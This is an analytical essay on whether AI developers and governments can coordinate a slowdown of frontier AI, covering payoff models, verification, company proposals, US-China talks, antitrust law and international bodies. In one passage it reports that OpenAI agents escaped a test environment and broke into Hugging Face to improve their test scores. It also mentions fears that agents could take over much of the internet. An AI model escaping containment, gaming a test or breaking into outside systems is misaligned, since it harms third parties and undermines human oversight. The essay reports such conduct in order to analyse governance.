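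In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither acted selfishly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies this idea to AI development. Everyone may be safer if all developers slow down together, but a company or country that slows down alone could fall behind commercially and strategically.

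Suppose countries A and B can each slow down AI development or race ahead. The numbers in the table are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If company B slows down, company A gets a payoff of 5 by slowing down too and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets nothing by slowing down and 2 by racing. So A races in both cases. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 2 when it could have had 5. Exchanging promises does not help, because A would still gain 3 by breaking its promise while B kept its own.

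Now suppose the two countries sign an agreement with inspections and penalties. Racing in secret still gains A 3, but if B finds out, A pays a penalty of 10. If the chance of detection is *q*, keeping the agreement pays when

10 × *q* > 3,

which means that *q* has to exceed 30%. At 20%, A still gains 1 on average by cheating (3 − 2). At 40%, it loses 1. The inspectors therefore don't have to catch every cheat. This is the same arithmetic as for a company's promise to a government, except that here punishment always follows detection. If B punished only half the breaches it found, *q* would have to exceed 60%.

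The simplest penalty is for B to start racing again. A's payoff then falls from 5 to 2, so A loses 3 in every later period and its total losses pass 10 only in the fourth. This threat is weak if A can win outright before then. If a secret sprint gained A 12 instead of 3, a penalty of 10 would not deter A even if B were certain to find out.

The payoffs also depend on what governments believe, and companies may be able to change those beliefs. Suppose a developer convinces A that racing alone would probably end with A losing control of its own AI, so A now values racing alone at 4 rather than 8. A then prefers to slow down as long as B does, so reassuring A about B would help more than threatening A.

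Beliefs can also rule out a deal. If B is behind and thinks a joint slowdown would keep it there, it might value the slowdown at only 1, less than the 2 it gets from a race. B would then refuse to sign, however good the inspections were.

### Raising the chance of detection

Developers can make it easier to catch cheating in at least three ways:

- They can report their use of computing power. A large gap between the chips a company owns and the work it reports would suggest a hidden training run.
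- They can give inspectors access to their offices, records and staff, who may know about projects that appear in no report.
- They can run shared tests. If a new model does far better than its reported training would explain, someone should ask why.

Suppose the reports would expose a hidden training run 10% of the time, the inspectors 15% and the tests 10%. If the three methods work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 69%. Together they catch it about 31% of the time, just above the threshold in the example. The real figure would probably be lower, because a company that falsifies its reports will also steer inspectors away from the hidden run.

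These methods work on companies that cooperate, but only a state can force an unwilling developer to accept inspections. States also have the satellites, spies and customs records to look for undeclared data centres abroad, and they can punish a breach with fines, sanctions or export controls. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests limiting the electricity, water and other resources that data centres use as a further source of leverage. A military laboratory would be especially hard to check, because no company can invite inspectors into it.

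In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic acknowledges that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", that their inputs have many ordinary uses, and that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". Its example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites. But such verification systems took decades to build, and Anthropic thinks there is much less time for AI. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that even this account understates the barriers to controlling the technology.

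### What the developers proposed

In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. It warned that AI might become able to design its own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or pause frontier development so that safety research and institutions could keep up. It expected to slow or pause its own development if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

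Anthropic believes a meaningful pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Someone would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic left these questions open but promised to research verification and to bring policymakers and other companies together to discuss them. Like the conditional commitments in its February safety policy, the offer depends on what rivals do.

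On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score better on the test. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

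The letter had 1,134 signatures on the day it was released, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the signatory list. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff, while xAI's employees were absent. The letter therefore shows that many senior researchers were worried, but not that most of the industry's workforce wanted a slowdown.

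In early September Pachocki went further, saying that no developer understood how to align and monitor its models well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Aligning a model means making its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend.

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. He explained that he had seen little value in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

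Amodei's plan has three steps, which depend on progressively more people:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, China above all.

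Anthropic committed only to the first step. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei ranked four possible deals for the third step from easiest to hardest. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, require tests before release, set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, or substantially limit the overall rate of development.

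Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. He welcomed federal standards but did not think OpenAI had to wait for them. He took pacing to mean that progress would still be rapid but slower than it could be, and he thought this tradeoff was worthwhile. Musk also responded favourably to the proposal. Within days, three fierce rivals had agreed on the general approach, but not on how fast AI development should proceed.

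In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined an American law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and some way to pace the frontier as a whole. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators and, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), was already running a "14-day version" of the speed limit internally.

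| 2026 | Proposal | What the companies would do alone | What depended on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | An option to slow or pause | Anthropic would research verification and hold discussions | Slowing down, which required rivals to do so verifiably |
| 28 July | International tools for controlling the pace | Nothing specific | The US government's support |
| 12 September | Evaluators, then limits among democracies, then a global deal | Anthropic and OpenAI would admit evaluators | Common limits, which required other companies and governments |
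| November | A law with five elements | Anthropic would take first steps, including an internal speed limit | Binding rules for every developer |

In June Anthropic wanted the option of a temporary pause, but in November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He can argue that slowing down was always the main point and that he had already ranked a pause as the hardest deal to reach. Still, a government that wanted to accept the companies' offer would have had trouble saying what the offer was. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how anyone would enforce it. Governments cannot want, check or enforce an undefined limit, so this is a problem for all three requirements.

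### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi spoke only briefly about AI safety when they met in Beijing in May. Huang was in the American delegation, but reports conflict on whether Altman was also in Beijing.

By September the subject had a larger place. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during their trade consultations before Xi's state visit to Washington, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". On 25 September the White House announced two results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical:

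- The countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in or before November.
- They agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The United States and China did not even agree on what to call the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement kept "AI".

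The agreement does not limit what either country may build, so it falls short of even the easiest deal on Amodei's list. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments". Trump wanted to leave regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi said AI should stay "under human control". An incident channel is still useful, because if an American AI agent accidentally attacked a Chinese bank, US officials could tell Beijing it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an act of war. But the channel does little for verification, because each government decides what to report.

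American technology executives attended the state dinner for Xi, which gave them unusual access to both presidents. But the White House accord that came out of the dinner is voluntary and does not slow development or involve China.

Neither government has moved much since. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), but it also accused the American side of fearmongering about AI. In early October Trump refused to support a slowdown. On 11 November *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said the dialogue had begun. Talks can help each side learn what the other would accept, which they need to know before they can agree on any limit. So far they have agreed to discuss the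 risks, but neither has agreed to make concessions.

### Objections to the companies' proposals

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports three main objections to the July letter. One came from the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Leavy (2026) made the same objection to Amodei's September plan in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

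The signatories wrote that no company or country could be expected to slow down alone, and they asked for the tools that would make a joint slowdown possible. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. Amodei argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". He compared a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

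Catalini's question is a good reason not to slow down alone, but it hardly counts against preparing for a joint slowdown. However, the replies do not show that China would want one. Amodei wrote in September that pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and in November that Washington should seek cooperation with China while keeping its export controls. To a Chinese official, this may look like a proposal to make China's second place permanent. China would then be in the position of country B in the case where B values a joint slowdown at only 1. The United States could improve the offer, for instance by relaxing its chip controls in return for inspections, which Amodei opposes. He may be right to refuse, since more chips would also help China to race if it left the agreement, but refusing makes his plan harder for Beijing to accept.

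Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected that the companies "could just stop". Anthropic had already replied in June that a pause by one developer would mostly change which company was in front. The model supports this reply, since a country or company that slows down alone gets 0 while its rival gets 8. But a company can still take smaller steps on its own. OpenAI paused part of its work on new models after the Hugging Face incident and said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. Sinofsky's objection is therefore stronger against a company that says it can make no sacrifice without a treaty than against one that takes those steps first. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He also noted in his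 newsletter that Amodei's concern had not been great enough to delay the sale.

A third group of critics suspects that the leading companies want to shut out their competitors. Aidan Gomez of Cohere warned that a handful of powerful developers in one country would set the standards and the pace for everyone else. Anthropic would benefit if everyone slowed down while it was ahead, and some observers noted that its June call came just as it was preparing to go public. Talk of dangerously powerful AI can also be good advertising. But a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement would most restrict the companies closest to achieving it, including Anthropic, while a smaller developer years behind could keep catching up. Rules requiring expensive audits of every model would favour large companies much more. Governments can therefore reduce the risk of shutting out competitors by applying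 the limits only to frontier models, whatever the companies' motives.

Some critics think the proposals are too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, said the July letter was "softpedaling". He argued that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about its safety as badly as experts disagree about AI. Mowshowitz replied that fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter. The vague wording attracted more than a thousand signatories, but it also left the US government free to do very little.

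Critics raised a more practical objection to Amodei's first step, the evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Elham Tabassi of Brookings told the Associated Press that the arrangement would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they made firm commitments public. In the model, evaluators raise the chance of detection but leave the penalty close to zero. If the penalty for cheating were 1 instead of 10, a company that gained 3 by cheating would still benefit even if it were certain to be caught.

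### Antitrust law

It may be illegal for American AI developers to agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause could look like an agreement to limit output, because rivals would be agreeing to hold back their products.

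The risk depends on the design. Felstead tests the law against a scheme that Alaga and Schuett set out in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and if a model fails, its developer stops working on it. The other developers hear about this and pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. This scheme could take three legal forms:

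| How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger a pause | Higher, because one company's failed test holds back another's product |
| The companies sign a joint agreement | Highest, because a court may treat it as a plain limit on output |

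This conflicts with the second and third requirements for feasibility. The commitments, notices to rivals, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work would also prove in court that the companies had made an agreement.

Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue regardless of the federal government's position.

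Felstead suggests new guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. Congress could solve the antitrust problem more thoroughly by requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a certain threshold, because developers who stop to comply with a law are not conspiring.

An antitrust exemption for the companies would be quicker, but it is controversial. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for one a ruse, and Gomez objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies" behind an antitrust waiver. Their worry is reasonable, because executives who may legally discuss how fast to release products could easily go on to discuss prices. Altman's position avoids part of the problem, because a company can admit evaluators, publish its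 tests and delay its own models without anyone's permission. It needs legal protection only for joint limits, and a law that applies to everyone is a safer way to set those than a private agreement among the leading companies. A treaty carried out through national laws would also avoid the problem.

### Whether the companies moved either government

The two presidents discussed AI briefly in May, and by September their countries had a formal dialogue and an incident channel on it. The companies campaigned for much of that time, and Altman said in July that he had talked to White House officials about the need for a slower pace. These efforts plausibly helped put AI on the agenda.

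But the governments had other reasons to talk. Mythos had exposed weak cyber defences in April, and the Hugging Face incident had shown that AI agents could attack outsiders unprompted. An incident channel is a more direct response to those events than to the July letter, whose signatories wanted tools for slowing development. American and Chinese officials had also discussed AI before the companies' campaign began, meeting in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

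The companies have so far not been granted their main request. The Trump administration has argued that international AI rules would hold the United States back against China. It also has an economic reason to be cautious, since roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, according to Axios, and slowing AI down would risk a crash. Trump heard from Amodei, Altman and Musk within the same few weeks that development should slow, but he still refused. The companies have even less influence in China, where the government does not depend on them and has reason to suspect an American plan that preserves an American lead.

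The companies have had more success with the part of an agreement they control. Two of them agreed to give evaluators access, and the White House accord then included outside audits. This may eventually help with verification, but only on the American side.

Congress may be more receptive than the president. Senators from both parties proposed forms of oversight in September, and Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. A law that limited how fast American developers could move would give American negotiators something to offer Beijing in return for Chinese limits. Trump could still veto the law, and a deal with Beijing would also need his support.

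## Ways to include companies in international rule-making

If governments agree to limit frontier AI, they will have to decide what part the companies play in writing the rules. Existing international bodies range from one that gives business a vote to one that tries to keep an industry out of policy-making altogether.

| Body | Who speaks | Who decides | What it publishes | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
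| International Labour Organization (ILO) | Governments, employers, workers | All three, by vote | Debates and delegates' votes | States that ratify, under ILO supervision |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Governments, companies, universities | Governments alone on treaties | Finished standards, but few working papers | Governments that write a standard into law |
| WHO tobacco treaty | Governments, approved health groups | Governments | Decisions and progress reports | States, through national law |
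| Financial Action Task Force, on money laundering | Governments, with banks consulted | Governments, by consensus | Standards, country reports, a list of weak countries | Governments and banks that avoid listed countries |
| Basel Committee, on bank safety | Central banks and supervisors, with banks consulted | Central banks and supervisors, by consensus | Drafts, comments, standards | National bank regulators |

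### Employers with a vote

The ILO has written conventions on working conditions since 1919. Each member state sends four delegates to its annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. The government chooses the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's main employers' and workers' organisations, and these delegates may vote against the government.

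An International Labour Organization convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Employers hold a quarter of the votes, so if everyone votes, they need about a sixth of the government delegates to join them to defeat one. They can also try to block a convention by abstaining, because abstentions don't count toward the quorum. In 2005 most employers abstained on a convention about work on fishing boats, and the vote fell one short of a quorum. The conference passed a revised version almost unanimously two years later.

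An ILO convention binds only the states that ratify it. Most employer delegates abstained on the 1996 convention on people who work at home, and fewer than 20 states have ratified it. They supported the 1999 convention against the worst forms of child labour, such as slavery, and by 2020 every ILO member had ratified it. Business support probably helped, but banning child slavery is also much easier to agree on than regulating home work.

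A vote gives employers some influence over enforcement too. In 2012 they objected that the ILO's experts had read a right to strike into a convention that does not mention one, and they blocked that year's review of the most serious cases. In 2023 the ILO asked the International Court of Justice to settle the dispute.

AI has no equivalent of the trade unions, which have as many votes as employers in the International Labour Organization (ILO), so someone would have to decide who represents patients, programmers or people misidentified by a police algorithm. On the other hand, ILO employers vote through national federations, not as individual firms. In a similar body for AI, Kenya's business delegate would probably represent companies that buy AI and would have the same vote as the American delegate, which would leave frontier developers in a minority even among the companies.

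### Members without a treaty vote

The ITU, a UN agency, allocates radio frequencies and writes technical standards for communications. Companies that pay an annual fee become "sector members". They can propose standards, draft texts and send engineers to study groups, but only governments vote on treaties.

Including companies works well when everyone gains from a common standard. For instance, the ITU and two other standards bodies produced H.264, a video format that lets one company's television play video recorded on another company's phone. It works much less well on political questions. At a 2012 conference in Dubai, only 89 of 144 states signed a revised telecommunications treaty. The United States and most European countries refused, mainly because they feared it would give governments more control over the internet. Google had no vote but had campaigned publicly against the treaty,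 and the American delegation included people from technology companies.

Companies with many engineers can shape international standards the most, and their home states know this. Daugirdas, in *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, notes that China passed laws in 2018 to encourage its companies to help set standards. By 2021 China held more than 30% of the leadership positions in the ITU's technical committees. Daugirdas argues that private actors take part in global governance only when states let them, and that states can withdraw this permission. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly finds that many groups join AI diplomacy but states keep the decisive role.

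An ITU-style process could suit questions such as how to measure a model's hacking ability. It is a poor way to decide how much hacking ability makes a model too dangerous to release, because developers benefit from different answers.

### Shielding policy from the tobacco industry

In 2000 a WHO inquiry into internal documents that tobacco companies had disclosed in American lawsuits found that the companies had worked for years to undermine the WHO's tobacco programme, partly through experts who hid their ties to the industry. Governments therefore wrote a safeguard into the 2003 tobacco treaty. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their health policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet the industry only when strictly necessary, to do so openly, and to refuse voluntary codes as a substitute for law.

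More than 180 parties have joined the treaty, and many have introduced smoking bans and health warnings. Article 5.3 has worked less evenly. Some governments own tobacco companies, and China's delegation has included officials from the agency that runs its state monopoly. The treaty also has no penalties. Smoking rates have fallen worldwide, but Steven Hoffman and colleagues, writing in the *BMJ* in 2019, found no evidence that the treaty had made global cigarette consumption fall faster.

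The reasons for keeping tobacco companies out of rule-making mostly do not apply to AI. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, and a health ministry needs little from the manufacturer to ban advertising. AI has many good uses, and testers need access to the developer's model. Still, governments could easily copy the tobacco rules on openness. If those rules had applied at Évian, leaders would have had to publish a record of the lunch themselves, and the public would not have depended on OpenAI's excerpts.

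A milder approach is to regulate contact with private actors instead of avoiding it. Developing countries led the effort to give the WHO general rules for such contact. According to Daugirdas, one reason was that by 2012 the Gates Foundation gave the WHO more money than any member state except the United States, nearly all of it for projects the foundation had chosen.

### The proposals from Évian

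At Évian, Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally work closely with other democracies. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, described it in detail four weeks later. Like FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator, it would work under federal oversight, and most of its money would probably come from the industry. It would work like this:

1. The body sets benchmarks that define a frontier model, and updates them as models improve.
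2. Developers voluntarily submit such models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them, together with federal agencies and national laboratories, for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an AI watchdog whose rules would cover foreign and open-weight models but exempt anything below the frontier. The watchdog could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger grew. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that independent members would hold a majority on the board, and that Hassabis wanted the watchdog running before the end of the year.

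He says little about other countries. Ideally, they would reach their own consensus, with the American framework as a starting point, but he mentions no seats for foreign governments. The wording "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer could comply by submitting a model the day before release.

Altman's proposal was international from the start. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", analyse risks impartially and give nations a place to cooperate. In July, Altman wrote in the *Financial Times* that the forum could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it would include government representatives and independent experts, and would make the technology available to countries and companies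 that follow the rules. Offering access would give the forum some leverage, but it has been clear since June 2026 that the US government can withdraw that access.

Amodei wanted the US-led coalition to cooperate on access to frontier models and on chip trade that excludes China, according to a source cited by The Next Web. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead. Such a coalition could set rules for its members, but it would be difficult to negotiate with China through it.

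### The Brookings reply

Brookings answered on 1 July that the G7 should accept the executives' offer with two changes. Governments and civil society should join the companies in the process, with governments overseeing it, and the resulting standards should be enforceable. They should also cover more than technical safety. For instance, they could require the companies to give other developers access to computing power and submit to audits of their conduct. (Google and Meta are among Brookings' donors, which the commentary discloses.)

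Its models for enforcement are the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and the Basel Committee. The G7 set up the FATF in 1989. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt. Brookings wrongly says that G7 leaders created the committee after the 2008 financial crisis, which is when it wrote a new set of standards, Basel III. The correct date makes the precedent less encouraging, because the committee took until 1988 to agree on its first standard for how much capital banks must hold. It could write Basel III within about two years because its members had worked together for decades.

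Both bodies show that rules can have force without a treaty. The FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks become more cautious about dealing with them. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

Basel standards are easier to avoid, because each country writes them into its own law. In 2014 the Basel Committee judged the EU "materially non-compliant" with parts of Basel III. In 2023 American regulators proposed a large increase in the capital that the biggest banks must hold. The banks lobbied hard against it, and in 2024 the regulators said they would roughly halve the increase.

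The examples of the FATF and the Basel Committee support the enforcement half of the Brookings proposal much better than the participation half, because both bodies consult companies and civil society but give them no seats. An industry can still win favorable rules through consultation. The Basel II rules of 2004 let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed, as the industry had urged, and many critics blamed this for leaving banks too weak in 2008. A rule that let AI developers design their own safety tests would carry a similar risk.

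### From an international forum to a private body

The White House took up a version of Hassabis's plan in July, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent involved. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said the FINRA model could work but listed several unsolved problems. Companies would be paying their own examiners, as banks paid the agencies that rated their securities before 2008. Allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would hesitate to accept an American body funded by industry. Because the body would see every developer's unreleased models, it would also become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

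The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies were now going ahead with the plan without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. The group's working title is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order for a federally supervised body had failed to win enough support within the administration.

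李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, on a Chinese financial news site, gives a fuller account of the same report. Opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang had stalled the order, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The new body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's testing centre. They did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations, and some people in the industry feared that the body would shut such competitors out of setting the standards.

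Accrediting auditors could be useful. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute also run tests, but the six signatories of the White House accord do choose their own auditors. An auditor who could lose accreditation would have more reason to be strict, though three of those signatories would control the body that grants it.

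Altman's international forum has made less progress. According to Stan, Altman asked the UN Security Council for global standards on 23 September, a day after the EU and 21 countries called for international supervision of the most advanced models. By early December, no forum had followed, and the three companies had not announced the launch of their own authority.

A private body can come under more public control over time. Daugirdas gives the example of the International Accounting Standards Board, which began as a project of professional associations in ten countries. By 2010, more than a hundred countries had adopted its standards. Critics complained that only commercial interests had a say, and the board came under the supervision of a state-controlled monitoring group. Governments had a reason to step in because they had already written the board's standards into law, and they do not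 yet have that reason to supervise the authority AI companies hold.

### Scientists without a mandate

Scientists from rival countries can also meet without any official standing, which diplomats call informal or "track two" diplomacy. These meetings have sometimes shown governments that an agreement was technically possible. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place earthquake sensors near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The two governments had argued for decades about monitoring on each other's territory, but American seismologists were monitoring near the site within weeks of this agreement.

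The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that scientists from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, with the knowledge of American and Chinese officials. Company scientists are useful at such meetings because they know how training runs work and what a developer could hide. For example, they could use a small data centre that contains no secrets to test a method for checking how chips are used, and a failed test would not embarrass either government.

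*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, draws on a survey and interviews with experts for a research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute. Ebner and colleagues conclude that cooperation is most feasible when nobody has to reveal sensitive details, for example when reporting incidents or agreeing on common terms for risks. With common terms, American and Chinese officials could use a new channel for reporting incidents without first arguing about what counts as one. The experts ranked companies lowest of all the groups in AI governance, mainly because of their profit motive and secrecy. Ebner and colleagues therefore recommend sending people who build models rather than policy or diplomatic staff.

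Such meetings can achieve only a limited amount. A scientist cannot commit a company, let alone a country, and has to respect trade secrets and export controls. Chinese participants may not feel free to contradict their government. American participants could create antitrust problems by talking with competitors about slowing down. Whatever the scientists work out has no effect until a government wants to use it. The seismologists in Kazakhstan proved that monitoring was possible, but a treaty banning all nuclear tests took another ten years and has still not come into force.

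### Pre-release testing under three designs

Suppose a rule says that nobody may release a frontier model until an outside laboratory has tested it for 30 days for dangerous hacking and biological abilities. If the model fails, its developer must fix it before release. Most of the argument will be about what counts as failing.

| Design | Risk of capture | Expertise | Likely compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
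| ILO-style conference | Medium | Uneven | Good where states ratify |
| Hassabis's standards body | High | Best | High in the US market, weak elsewhere |
| FATF-style body of governments | Lower, but real | Good in a few countries | High in small states, doubtful in the largest |

In an **ILO-style conference**, companies could delay the rule but not write it alone. They could still argue for years over whether a particular model had failed its tests, as employers have argued over the right to strike. Delegates from business federations would know little about testing, so the conference would need a technical committee. Slowness would be a serious weakness, since the ILO's fishing convention took ten years to come into force after adoption. An AI convention would therefore have to impose a general duty to test and let the committee update the tests. The United States might not join. It has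 ratified only 14 of the ILO's roughly 190 conventions, and without it the rule would miss most frontier developers.

**Hassabis's standards body** would have the money to hire excellent testers and could change its tests every few months. It would also have the greatest risk of capture, because the companies would pay for it, advise on its first tests and employ most of the people qualified to work there. An independent majority on the board would reduce that risk, as long as its members did not expect to work for a developer later. Once testing became compulsory, nearly every large developer would comply to avoid losing American customers. But a developer that failed the test could still sell its model outside the United States, in Nairobi for example, and if it published the weights abroad, Americans could download them too.

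A **body of governments like the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)** would take written comments from developers and borrow their engineers, but governments would decide what counts as failing. They would inspect one another's enforcement and list countries that allow the release of untested models. Governments might still protect their own companies, as the United States did for its drug and computer industries in the TRIPS talks on intellectual property. Few governments have testers as good as Britain's, so the others would have to rely on shared laboratories. Listing would work against a small country that needs foreign chips and models. It would hardly work against the United States or China, because few members could realistically cut off either one. This design therefore needs both countries to take part willingly.

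Governments could combine the last two designs by setting the pass mark themselves and having a well-funded technical body run the tests. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that companies fund shared testing equipment, but not the work of defining what "safe" means. The testers would also need a legal right to access the models, which Britain's institute lacked when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.
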